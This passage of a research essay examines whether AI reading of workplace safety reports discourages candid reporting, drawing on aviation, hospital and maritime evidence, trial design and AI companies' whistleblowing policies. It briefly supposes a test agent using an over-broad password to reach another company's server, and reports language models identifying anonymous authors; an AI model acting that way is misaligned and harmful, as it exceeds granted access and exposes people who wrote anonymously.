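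A cautious user can require higher confidence and accept fewer matches. In Desai and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. But a manager who wants a name may accept a weaker answer, and weak answers are unstable. When the team ran the same Reddit comments through the model five times, it gave the same name every time for only a third of them, and most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. *AgentDoxx* also reports that candidates can vary between runs, especially when the person has a common kind of job.

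Someone wrongly accused of writing a report can't easily defend themselves, because the real author has good reason to stay quiet. Colleagues who see this happen learn that not filing a report doesn't keep them safe, and they may blame whoever did file.

### What reporters think software can do

What people write in a report depends partly on whether they believe it can be traced to them, and the most striking stories about tracing involve people who are easy to trace. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper described how Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts and even from schoolwork. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, warned readers that AI would soon be able to identify many of them. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that snippets of 150 words had been enough, but added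 that the model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. A nurse who has published nothing under her name but reads only the headline may leave a skipped check out of her report for fear of being identified, even though the model could not identify her.

People can also trust de-identification while knowing its limits. In *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, 17 of 18 members of a British citizens' jury were at least somewhat comfortable with a computer de-identifying patients' notes, and all 18 were at least somewhat comfortable if a person worked alongside it. They still worried that removing identifiers does not always make a text anonymous. But the jurors were considering research on patients, and had no reason to fear that a researcher would discipline them.

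Part of reporters' worry is about software that does not exist yet. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, nearly twice the share for Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. A safety report can stay on file for decades, so a seafarer whom today's tools cannot identify could still reasonably leave something out because the company might be able to identify them from the same file in five years.

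## What changes in protection and feedback have done to reporting

A seafarer who fears that the company will trace a report is mostly afraid of what the company would do next. If the rules on how companies may respond matter more than who or what reads the reports, reporting should rise or fall when those rules change and the readers stay the same. Aviation has changed such rules several times, with people reading the narratives each time. These cases can show how strongly protections affect reporting, but not how much difference a machine reader would make.

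### The move from the regulator to NASA

In spring 1975, a year before NASA's system began, the FAA launched its own reporting programme. It waived penalties for most people who promptly reported an incident, and for anyone else involved. William Reynard, who later directed the NASA system, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA also promised not to use the information against the person who supplied it. Pilots and controllers distrusted the programme anyway. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, partly attributes this distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

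NASA took over the reporting program in April 1976, and the waiver stayed much the same. According to Eisenbraun, the number of reports rose about tenfold. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. Billings, one of the founders, recorded 1,464 in the first quarter.

The size of the increase is uncertain because accounts of the starting point differ. A tenfold rise to 5,000 implies that the FAA received about 500 reports a year. But in an article from AOPA, the US association for private pilots, Linda Connell recalls that the FAA's programme had received no reports after six months. Either way, NASA received thousands of reports where the FAA had received few.

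Because the waiver already existed, the independent recipient looks like the main cause. But the main aviation organisations, most of which had opposed the FAA's programme, also agreed to recommend the new one after the FAA made minor changes, such as keeping airlines' names out of the database. NASA also produced visible results quickly. In the first quarter, it sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards and received responses to 108 of them, 70 of which reported that action was under way. The figures can't separate the effect of independence from the effects of endorsement and feedback, though the organisations might not have endorsed a scheme that the FAA still ran.

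Software played a small part in the NASA system even then. According to Eisenbraun, a computer automatically searched the processed reports for trends at regular intervals. This evidently did not keep people from reporting, but analysts had already removed the names from those reports.

### What happened when the FAA cut back immunity

In 1968 the FAA began giving immunity to people who reported near midair collisions. Eisenbraun writes that the agency revoked the immunity after about a year, reports then fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the scheme. This would be a useful comparison because reports went to the same agency with and without immunity. However, the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) states that the immunity lasted until 31 December 1971 and that the agency still wanted reports afterwards. Eisenbraun relies on 1979 congressional testimony by John Winant,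 the president of a business aviation association, who was trying to save the immunity in NASA's system. The account gives no counts, so the size of the fall is unknown.

Winant was responding to Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, who wanted to end the exemption from penalties for people who reported to NASA. Bond said the exemption had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Pilots' and controllers' organisations warned that ending the exemption would harm reporting.

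The two sides compromised. Until July 1979, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. Afterwards, the waiver covered only people who could prove they had filed their own report within ten days and who had no earlier violation on record. The FAA could also record a new violation against them, but it would not fine them or suspend their licence.

Reporting grew after the change. NASA had received about 17,000 reports by 1979, or some 5,500 a year. Reynard puts the total at over 297,000 after 19 years, which implies roughly 17,500 a year since the compromise. Growing air traffic probably explains part of the increase. The new rule may also have contributed, because two pilots who could once have relied on a single report now each had to file one. A protection that rewards filing can therefore increase the number of reports without increasing the number of incidents reported.

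The share of reports that reveal human error is also a rough indication of candour. A NASA official told Congress in 1979 that it was 70%, and Reynard puts it at more than 70% in the mid-1990s. Reynard adds that most reporters frankly admit their own mistakes. The share includes errors by other people and indicates little about how much detail reporters gave, but the narrower waiver had no obvious effect on it.

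One reason may be that the FAA left another protection in place. Reynard distinguishes use immunity, which stops the regulator from using the report itself as evidence, from transactional immunity, which spares the reporter a penalty even if the evidence comes from elsewhere. The 1979 compromise narrowed transactional immunity, but the FAA wrote use immunity into its regulations the same year. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that "use immunity is essential".

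Most reporters also faced little risk of a penalty. Eisenbraun cites a study that found only about 3% of reports involved matters on which the FAA might take enforcement action. Some of the other reports may have come from people who weren't sure whether they had broken a rule, and the waiver would have reassured them.

### Denmark's reports became public, then secret

In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. Reports still went to the authority, but outsiders could now read them too. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007).

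This is some of the best evidence that reporters care about where a report may end up, but it is just a slide comparing two annual totals. The authority had campaigned for a law to keep reports secret, so it had an interest in the comparison. Airlines had also complained about the disclosure, and the fall may partly reflect decisions by companies rather than individual pilots.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001 so that prosecutors could no longer use a report against the person who filed it. Disclosing a report also became illegal, and SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes it as a punishable offence. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) says that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 870 came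 from air traffic control and described types of events that staff had not previously reported. The increase lasted, and reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

The same law also made it illegal not to report. Some of the increase must come from that duty, and no figures separate its effect from that of the protections. Reynard warns that compulsory systems may bring in more but shallower reports, because people are unsure how the recipient will use them. The halving after 1997 is therefore better evidence about voluntary reporting than the rise after 2001.

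Publication doesn't always have such an effect. In 2007, when NASA was under pressure to publish its survey of airline pilots, Terry McVenes, a safety official from the pilots' union, warned Congress that releasing raw data could undermine pilots' confidence in voluntary programmes. NASA published the answers in redacted form. By 2017 its reporting system was receiving more than 7,900 reports a month, according to NASA, well over twice its average since 1976. This growth does not prove McVenes wrong, because the redaction may have reassured pilots and much of the growth probably came from airlines passing on their staff's reports.

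### When airlines and unions disagreed about discipline

Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews staff reports. The committee can recommend training or other corrective action, which is meant to replace punishment. At the time, each programme expired after two years unless all three parties agreed to renew it.

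Pilots' reporting programmes lapsed at Delta in 2006 and at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that the airlines and unions said they supported the programmes but disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. At American, the union accused the company of using reports to discipline captains for unintentional mistakes, according to NBC DFW.

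Other motives may have played a part. American's programme ended during contract negotiations, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008), so either side could have been using it to bargain. The airline and union restored it five months later. At Comair, the mechanics' union withdrew from the airline's programme in August 2010, and its president told AIN that members no longer had "any faith" in how the programme was run. FlightGlobal reported that the union, which represented 530 mechanics, claimed the airline had disciplined members who filed reports.

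These disputes show that a conflict over discipline can close a reporting channel to every worker at once, including those who would have kept using it. They don't show how many reports the airlines lost, or whether individual pilots had already become more guarded. AeroSafety World repeats an estimate that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. It gives no data for the figure, which is far larger than the fall in Denmark.

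In a more recent case, from Canada, ALPA says that a vice president at PAL Aerospace authorised a pilot's dismissal because of information in the pilot's own safety report. The union also says that most pilots at a sister airline, PAL Airlines, do not routinely file reports because they fear retaliation from their employer, even though filing would normally protect them from action by the Canadian regulator.

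This is only ALPA's account, given while the union was negotiating a contract with PAL Airlines that it wanted to include protections for people who file reports. The account leaves out what the pilot had reported and how many reports the airlines receive. According to ALPA, the group's executives replied that they did not control labour matters at PAL Aerospace. Nothing in the account suggests that software was involved, and a manager with the power to dismiss someone could do so over a single report without it.

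NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002, warns that when companies run their own reporting schemes, reporters may be less than forthcoming about their mistakes and companies may suppress unflattering information. NASA runs the national alternative, so it is not a neutral judge, but the paper also credits company schemes with collecting local detail that might never reach a national system.

William Voss, then head of Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the two-year renewals because they made the programmes fragile. Rory Kay, ALPA's safety chairman, wanted to keep some form of renewal because the people in charge change and have to earn trust again. An airline may also have to earn trust again when it replaces a keyword tool with a language model, and a renewal date would give staff a chance to negotiate what the new software may do with their reports.

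### Whether the law covers the software

A company's promise of confidentiality does not necessarily bind a court. After a 2006 Comair crash in Kentucky killed 49 people, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's ASAP reports. The judge reasoned that Congress could have protected such reports by law but had never done so.

Some reports do have legal protection. The US government's maritime near-miss programme, SafeMTS, operates under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. The act allows an agency to use identifiable records only for statistical purposes, not for law enforcement or to regulate a particular person or company. It also protects text that identifies someone only indirectly. Wilful disclosure can lead to five years in prison.

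In civil aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 allows authorities and companies to use incident reports only to maintain or improve aviation safety, not to attribute blame or liability. Employers may not penalise staff because of a report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Only designated safety staff may see names, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary.

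| Question | US statistics act | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a software contractor obey it? | Yes, if it works as the agency's agent and agrees in writing to comply | The airline must keep reports confidential, so it should impose the same duty by contract |
| Can someone train a model on the reports? | Probably, for the agency's statistical work, but not for an unrelated product | Probably, to improve aviation safety, but not for an unrelated product |
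| Can someone search for one person's reports? | Not to discipline or prosecute that person | Not to assign blame, but a safety investigation may justify it |

Legislators wrote both laws before organisations began using language models on safety reports, so the answers about training are interpretations of general wording. The use of outside contractors is more familiar. Reynard describes how NASA hired Battelle, a private research institute, which came to do most of the processing of its aviation reports.

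The two laws differ most in how they treat the employer. The US act protects the copy that the government holds, but the shipping company keeps its own copy and can search it under its own rules. The EU regulation applies to the airline's own files, so it is more useful to a pilot who fears the airline.

Even so, a pilot would struggle to prove that a manager had misused a search. ALPA points out that retaliation can take subtler forms than dismissal, such as refusing to promote a first officer or imposing unusual training requirements. A manager could find an old admission with a search, retaliate in one of these ways, and give another reason for it. A record of every search, open to the union or an outside auditor, would make such misuse easier to detect.

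Pilots already have a comparable safeguard for flight recordings. According to ALPA, airlines use a "gatekeeper", a pilot chosen by the union who can identify a flight's crew and call them. Managers receive the crew's explanation without the names. An airline could apply the same rule to searches of written reports, so that a manager who needed more detail would have to ask the gatekeeper.

### Other reasons for not reporting

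Legal protection does not address many of the reasons people don't report. A review of airport reporting by the US National Academies lists nine barriers that Bridges identified in 2000. They include fear of discipline, but also teasing by colleagues, a lack of incentive, managers who discourage near-miss reports and confusion about what counts as a near miss. One airport in the review received more reports after it trained staff in what to report and how, which suggests that some staff had not known.

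In *Understanding incident reporting* (MacKenzie, 2015), 689 workers at twelve New Zealand organisations rated their reasons for reporting or not reporting. They considered positive reasons most important, followed by practical and then negative ones. Training, an easy form and a reasonable time to complete it were all associated with more reporting.

This seems to contradict the idea that fear dominates, but the sample probably included few people with much to fear. The workers in it said they reported 86% of the incidents they experienced, including accidents, which are hard to hide. Workers may also find it easier to tell a researcher that a form is too long than that they fear their manager.

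In a study by Probst and Estrada, summarised by the National Academies, employees who saw a poor safety climate or lax enforcement left more than three accidents unreported for every one they reported. Those whose supervisors enforced safety policies had far fewer accidents and reported all of them. Enforcing the rules therefore doesn't necessarily discourage reporting, provided staff can tell enforcement from punishment for speaking up. But the study relied on employees' own accounts of their accidents and attitudes, and people who have had several accidents may think worse of their employer because of them.

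Safety culture is only weakly linked to incident reporting in English hospitals. Kaya, Ustebay and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, used staff surveys from 109 National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts between 2017 and 2021 to predict 18 measures of incident reporting. They divided each measure's results into three equal groups, such as low, medium and high, and tried 14 machine learning methods. The best model put 58.5% of cases in the right group, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

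That model predicted the total number of incidents, which depends partly on a trust's size. It predicted the other measures, including incidents per 1,000 bed days, less accurately. The team also assigned records to the training and test sets at random, so the model had usually been trained on other years' data from the trusts it was tested on. It may have learned to recognise particular trusts as well as their safety culture.

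The individual results are also hard to interpret. For example, harassment by colleagues was associated with more reports at trusts that reported a lot and fewer at the others. Kaya and colleagues suggest that staff may report some harassment as an incident, while other harassment makes them less willing to report. The study does not test legal protections, but it suggests that a hospital cannot judge its staff's trust by the number of reports it receives.

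### Whether reporters hear back

Reynard thought that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. By the mid-1990s, NASA was replying to each reporter by post within days. The envelope contained the dated identification strip, a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest safety newsletter, and analysts could add a personal note. The strip served as proof for the waiver, so the reply gave reporters protection as well as feedback.

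Local discussion may matter as much as a reply from a national body. In a study by Okuyama and colleagues that the National Academies describe, nurses were less afraid to report incidents and more willing to do so on wards where staff and safety managers discussed incidents and their causes. The discussions may have reduced nurses' fear, or managers may have found it easier to hold discussions where staff already trusted one another.

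The Danish authority's experience is similarly ambiguous. After its reports drew attention to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, it began a broad campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen shows that recorded incursions in private aviation rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have first led people to report more incursions and then helped prevent them, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

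NASA's figures suggest that people will keep reporting even if few reports lead to an alert. In the first quarter that its system operated, NASA issued about one alert for every 11 reports. By 2017 it had issued more than 6,350 alerts from over 1,485,000 reports, or about one for every 234. Later reports may often have described hazards that NASA already knew about, and reporters still received the newsletter and the waiver.

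It is unclear whether machine analysis has made feedback faster. The maritime project's 2025 analysis used records going back to 2020, so some seafarers' accounts were about five years old when it was published. The tests of language models on maritime, aviation and hospital reports assessed the models' output and did not measure how long reporters waited for an answer.

Text analysis software could shorten some delays. Bond complained in 1979 that much of the information the FAA received from NASA's system was nearly a year old. But NASA could thank reporters within days without such software, and most of the remaining delay may come from waiting for someone to agree to a repair.

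## What reporting figures can show, and the study that would answer the question

Incident reports in Denmark halved after outsiders gained access to them, but no published study appears to have measured reporting before and after an organisation told its staff that software would read their reports. Nor does any study appear to have surveyed or interviewed reporters who had been told. The direct evidence consists of opinions, such as the warning to NASA that automatic processing could harm safety. Participants in the Flight Safety Foundation forum suggested "better reporting quality" as one measure of an AI project's success, but offered no measurements of it.

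The closest attempt comes from the maternity service of a British teaching hospital. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) used two AI tools to find themes in 400 incident reports from 2024, then interviewed 14 clinicians between April and June 2025. The interviews were about what staff report, how easy the system is to use and what feedback they get. The published findings do not cover how staff felt about software reading their reports.

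They do show how guarded staff can be with human readers. The hospital's system was not anonymous, which discouraged staff from writing openly about colleagues' behaviour. Staff, especially junior ones, often left out bullying and conflict because they feared escalation, and the 400 reports contained little about either. Any test of whether machine reading reduces candour would therefore start from reports that already omit a good deal.

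### Figures from systems that adopted text analysis

NASA had been developing text mining for its aviation reports for several years by 2012, according to Route Fifty. It received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 107,879 in 2019. The number fell 39% in the first year of the pandemic but was back up to 106,087 in 2023. Text mining evidently did not stop the total from growing, but many pilots may not have known about it. NASA's 50th anniversary newsletter, from April 2026, describes how expert staff screen each report and does not mention text mining. The total would also rise if another airline began forwarding its staff's reports, even if no pilot wrote more reports.

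England's health service is more open about its national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which it developed between 2017 and 2022. According to NHS England's user FAQ, *Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) Service*, one of the system's first uses of machine learning is to remove identifying details from the free text. Rules and human data officers back up the software. Many staff may never have seen the page, but those who did may have been reassured to learn that software helps protect people's identities.

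Staff recorded 855,535 events in the last three months of 2025, according to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. Comparing this with totals from the previous system would be misleading, because staff can now also record risks, outcomes and examples of good care.

Railway workers in Great Britain report hazards, known as close calls, by email or phone app. *From free-text to structured safety management* gives a total of about 200,000 reports a year and describes a partly automated method of sorting them by hazard. The researchers extracted 219,231 records covering 17 months from October 2013, a lower rate of about 155,000 a year, so reporting was probably growing. But workers had filed these records before the researchers analysed them, so the figures cannot show how workers reacted to the analysis. The same is true of *Data mining to gain intelligence from routine incident reporting*,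 which examined 133,893 incidents that staff at a hospital trust in Coventry and Warwickshire had recorded since 2005.

### Why the same total can have different causes

Even a health system that announced its software on a known date would have trouble interpreting its report totals. The number of reports equals the number of reportable events multiplied by the share that staff report, and managers usually know neither. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 reportable events in a year and staff report 20% of them, which gives 1,000 reports. The hospital then announces that software will read the reports, and it receives 900 the next year.

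| Possible explanation | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care became safer | 4,500 | 20% | 900 |
| Staff held back | 5,000 | 18% | 900 |
| Care became less safe and staff held back more | 6,000 | 15% | 900 |

The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a reporting programme for US charter operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) records a drop from 210 reports in January 2025 to 146 in June, and lists the season, safer flying, better training and lower participation as possible reasons.

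According to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the programme received 2,079 reports in the whole year. Of these, 1,072 came in the first half, so the second half averaged 168 a month and reporting partly recovered after June. The foundation took the year-to-year drop in reports as an encouraging sign of better safety, but planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

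NASA has interpreted a rise in reports just as favourably, calling its 2023 surge a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Both organisations may be right about their own figures, but if a fall is taken to mean safer flying and a rise to mean a healthier culture, neither can reveal a problem.

Report totals give some information about staff trust. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found higher reporting rates at English hospital trusts that kept reports confidential and gave staff feedback, and lower rates at trusts that staff believed had punished reporters. But these hospitals may also differ in their patients and staffing, and Kaya and colleagues found that staff survey answers predicted reporting only weakly.

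Comparing reports of minor events with reports of serious ones, which are harder to hide, can help show whether staff have become less willing to report. Reports at the Coventry trust rose between 2007 and 2016. The researchers thought the cause might be fuller wards, staff training, easier access to the system, a stronger reporting culture or simply more incidents. Low-harm reports increased while moderate- and high-harm reports stayed level, which would fit a growing willingness to report. If software discouraged reporting, low-harm reports might fall while the others stayed level. However, the study also found more reporting where there were more registered nurses, so a hospital that cut nursing posts in the month it introduced software could mistake the resulting drop in reports for fear of the software.

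Organisations also tend to change several things at once. They may introduce new software alongside a new form and a publicity campaign, and Denmark introduced its legal protections together with a duty to report. AI can now help to write reports as well as read them. InPhase, the company whose reporting system the maternity service used, promotes such tools in *One in three NHS staff have never reported a patient safety incident*, which repeats a claim that AI form-filling is "designed to deliver a 200% increase in near-miss reporting".

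That is a marketing claim about what a product should do, but even a much smaller increase could hide a chilling effect. Suppose automated text analysis deterred 300 of a hospital's usual 1,000 reports, and easier forms doubled the remaining 700 to 1,400. The hospital would see more reports than before and might conclude that staff had welcomed the software.

### Counting events without relying on staff

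Researchers need a count of events that does not come from staff to tell whether a drop in reports reflects fewer events or less reporting. Gillespie and Reader derived such a count in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, using software to search for safety incidents in 146,685 pieces of online feedback from patients and families about 134 English hospital trusts from 2013 to 2019.

The software found 98% of the incidents, but only 69% of the comments it flagged described one. For every 1,000 comments it flags, about 690 describe incidents, and it misses about 14 others that do. It therefore overcounts incidents, though this matters less for tracking changes over time if the error rate stays steady.

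The number of incidents that patients described was linked to hospitals' death rates but had almost no relationship with the number that staff reported (correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.19). According to the patients' accounts, staff had not noticed 89% of the incidents and had left 21% unresolved.

Much of what is missing from staff reports may therefore have little to do with fear, since nobody can report an event they did not notice. But patients can be wrong about what staff noticed, and those who post comments may not be typical. Patients are also unaware of most near misses. A sleeping patient would never know that a nurse had set a morphine pump to ten times the right rate and then corrected it. Patients' comments are most useful for comparison with staff reports over time. If staff reports fell after an announcement about software while patients kept describing as many incidents,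 staff would most likely be holding back.

Equipment can count the near misses that patients do not see. Suppose a hospital's pumps log 400 tenfold dosing errors that someone corrected within minutes in the year before the announcement, and another 400 in the year after. Staff report 80 of the first 400 and 72 of the second. The share they report has fallen from 20% to 18%, and safer care cannot be the reason. The hospital needs only the total numbers of errors logged and reported each year, and does not have to match any log entry to a nurse. This matters because a study that linked individual reports to other records could frighten the people whose candour it was trying to measure.

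### Measuring candour

Report length is the easiest measure of candour and the least reliable. The frank report about the morphine pump is about three times as long as the guarded one. But railway close-call reports range from a few words to several hundred, and some workers type them on a small screen with cold or gloved hands. Beecham and colleagues attribute the short, task-focused reports they found partly to the form's compulsory fields. Language models can also lengthen a report without adding facts.

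Specificity is a better measure, and coders could score it by giving a point for each useful detail, such as the time, the wrong setting, the warning that appeared and the reason the nurse dismissed it. An AI form that asks for these details would raise the score, so researchers should keep the form unchanged while testing the effect of machine reading.

Coders could also note whether reporters admit their own part in the event. The share of reports with such an admission can mislead. If 800 of 1,000 reports contain one before the announcement and 680 of 800 do afterwards, the share rises from 80% to 85% even though 120 fewer reports contain one. Comparing the number of admissions with an independent total, such as the errors in the pump log, avoids this mistake.

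The most revealing measure is how well reports agree with independent records, because this comparison can expose omissions. If a pump log shows that someone cleared a dose warning and the report doesn't mention the warning, the report is incomplete, although the nurse may have forgotten it. Because this check requires matching individual reports to records, an outside team would have to do it, with the reporters' consent, and give the employer only totals.

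People who do not know when or where a report came from should do at least some of the coding. Software could help code a large number of reports, but its reliability depends on what it is coding for. Patient Safety Learning's *Analysing hospital responses to patient-reported safety incidents online using large language models* (2026) summarises a study in which a language model reliably coded whether hospitals engaged with patients' comments, but the results on whether the hospitals had learned anything were inconclusive. Indirect admissions of error may be similarly hard to code.

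### A trial with a random starting date

The most convincing test would be a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals switch to machine reading in random order. Several dozen hospitals would start with human readers only. Each month, a lottery would select a few to switch to machine reading and tell their staff. Researchers would compare each hospital's figures from before and after its switch. They would use the hospitals that had not yet switched to estimate what would have happened anyway, including the effects of a harsh winter or a scandal in the news.

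The lottery would also decide which version of the change each hospital introduces.

| Group | What changes on the starting date |
|---|---|
| Notice only | Staff learn that software will read their reports and who can see the results |
| Notice and faster feedback | Reporters also hear within a week what the hospital is doing about the event |
| Notice and guarantee | An enforceable agreement also bars the employer from using reports for discipline |
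| Human comparison | Staff learn that an additional human analyst will read their reports |

The study includes the human comparison group because any notice reminds people that somebody reads what they write. If reporting fell equally in that group and the notice-only group, the effect would not be specific to software. A hospital cannot pass a law, so the agreement it would sign with the staff's unions substitutes for a legal guarantee. The agreement would presumably have the usual just-culture exceptions.

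The lottery should select whole hospitals, because nurses on different wards talk to one another. The main results would be the share of independently recorded events that staff report and the number of admissions of error in those reports. The trial should run for well over a year after the last hospital switches, since some people may become afraid only after a colleague gets into trouble.

A simple comparison of two groups gives an idea of the size such a trial would need. Suppose the control group expects N reports and the researchers want to detect a 10% fall, a difference of 0.1N. If reports arrive independently, the variance of that difference is N + 0.9N, or 1.9N. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times its standard deviation:

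0.1N = 2.8 × √(1.9N)

This gives N ≈ 1,490, so the control group needs about 1,500 expected reports. The number grows quickly as the effect shrinks, and detecting a 5% fall would require about 6,100.

Reports are not independent, though. The charter programme's 2,079 reports described only 1,458 events, and one enthusiastic manager can raise reporting across a whole hospital. If this clustering multiplies the variance by five, the control group needs about 7,500 reports.

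A factor of five is plausible. It would arise if hospitals averaged 400 reports each and their underlying rates varied by about 10% for unrelated reasons, since 1 + 400 × 0.1² = 5. The trial would then need about 19 hospitals in each group. Collecting ten times as many reports from each hospital would reduce the number only to 16, because extra reports don't reduce the differences between hospitals.

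Staff in England record more than 9,000 events a day, so recruiting hospitals for a study would be harder than finding enough reports. By contrast, a study of the charter programme could not detect a 10% fall in reporting within a year, even if every operator took part.

A simulator study would be a cheaper first step. Crews could fly the same session with the same built-in trap, then file a report after receiving a notice, chosen at random, that either a human or a machine would read it. The researchers would know what each crew had done, so they could see what the reports left out. But crews would have little to fear from admitting a mistake in a simulator, so the study would probably underestimate any chilling effect.

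England may also provide a natural test. The law firm Ashfords' briefing *'World-first' AI early-warning for NHS patient safety* describes a planned system that would automatically analyse hospital data and staff reports for signs of declining care. Unusual clusters could lead the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, to inspect a hospital earlier, so a ward that reports frankly could attract inspectors.

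NHS England's *data principles* warn that presenting the national data inappropriately could discourage recording. If the new system started in different regions on different dates, researchers could compare the regions. Ideally, they would first collect patients' comments and equipment logs for a year.

### Whether to tell reporters

Researchers could learn more by adding a group of hospitals where software analyses the reports but nobody tells the staff. This would separate the effect of knowing about the software from the effect of any improvements it brings, such as faster repairs. There is also a case for not telling staff outside a trial if an organisation uses the software only to count causes, because an announcement might alarm people about a risk that has hardly changed.

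The case against secrecy is stronger. Reporters decide what to admit partly by considering who will read it, and they cannot weigh a risk they do not know about. A new manager who wants to search for a name can also break a promise to use the software only for totals. If staff found out, they would have good reason to doubt the programme's other promises, including confidentiality. Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation forum wanted organisations to tell staff the purpose and limitations of such tools before introducing them.

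Hospitals waiting for their starting date can continue with human readers alone, so a trial does not need a secret group. But telling staff that researchers are checking whether they become less frank could change what they write. The trial could tell staff truthfully who and what reads their reports, withhold only the question under study, and explain it afterwards. That would still be more honest than the Swiss internet experiment, which disguised its subject. An ethics committee and the unions would need to approve the full plan first.

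The trial could also put patients at risk if the notice discouraged people from reporting real hazards. An independent committee should therefore compare the equipment logs with the reports during the trial and be able to stop it. The software should not analyze reports filed before the starting date unless their writers agree, because those writers had no notice.

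## What this means for AI companies' internal safety channels

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, too few for a trial that needs dozens of employers, so they will have to rely on evidence from hospitals, airlines and the internet when deciding how to handle staff concerns. Their staff are often the first to see a model behave dangerously, and the companies already have software that can scan almost everything those staff write at work.

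AI companies' channels mostly serve whistleblowing, in which staff raise concerns about what colleagues or leaders are doing, whereas pilots often report their own mistakes. But AI staff have near misses too. For example, an engineer might give a test agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, a password with wider access than the test needs. If the agent uses it to reach another company's server and someone stops it before it does any damage, the logs will record what the agent did, but only the engineer can explain that the whole team reuses an old password because getting a narrower one takes two days.

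### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) encourages staff to discuss AI safety concerns in the normal course of work. Those who are uncomfortable doing so, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance reviews each concern with experts on the subject and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. It may also conclude that the right people are already making the decision.

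OpenAI tells staff that it cannot use metadata from its reporting line, the technical information attached to a message, to work out who sent an anonymous report. Compliance can still ask the reporter questions through the line, which is often impossible with anonymous schemes. The policy does not mention automated reading, so it neither permits nor forbids using software to summarise or search the reports.

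The policy bars any adverse action against people for raising concerns in good faith, from dismissal to deliberate isolation, but it allows "honest feedback or performance management". It does not promise that people who admit a mistake will avoid a penalty for it. This would matter to the engineer with the old password, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper system access and bypassing access controls. US pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA have a limited waiver of penalties.

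Anthropic has a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, analysed the first version of the channel's rules that Anthropic published. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX, and reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The rules prohibit retaliation, but they cover only breaches of that policy, and Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published.

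An officer who oversees a safety policy may have taken part in the decision that someone is reporting. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed this by having reports about the officer's own conduct go to board members. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that the company also publicly lists three main channels for AI safety concerns, with confidentiality protections.

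Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the same assessment. Its staff could use the channels in Google's general code of conduct, which also prohibits retaliation.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that four companies said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain. But AIWI points out that staff usually cannot enforce a company's internal policy in court. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers may start internally, so this figure does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally.

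### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give staff who manage the most serious risks a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, though not with any officer or director accused in the report. The law has no specific rule on using software to analyse the text of reports.

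The danger has to be very large, however. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the threshold for protected safety disclosures as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the act itself (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record*, 2025). The engineer's near miss would probably meet neither test, although a company could learn a great deal from it.

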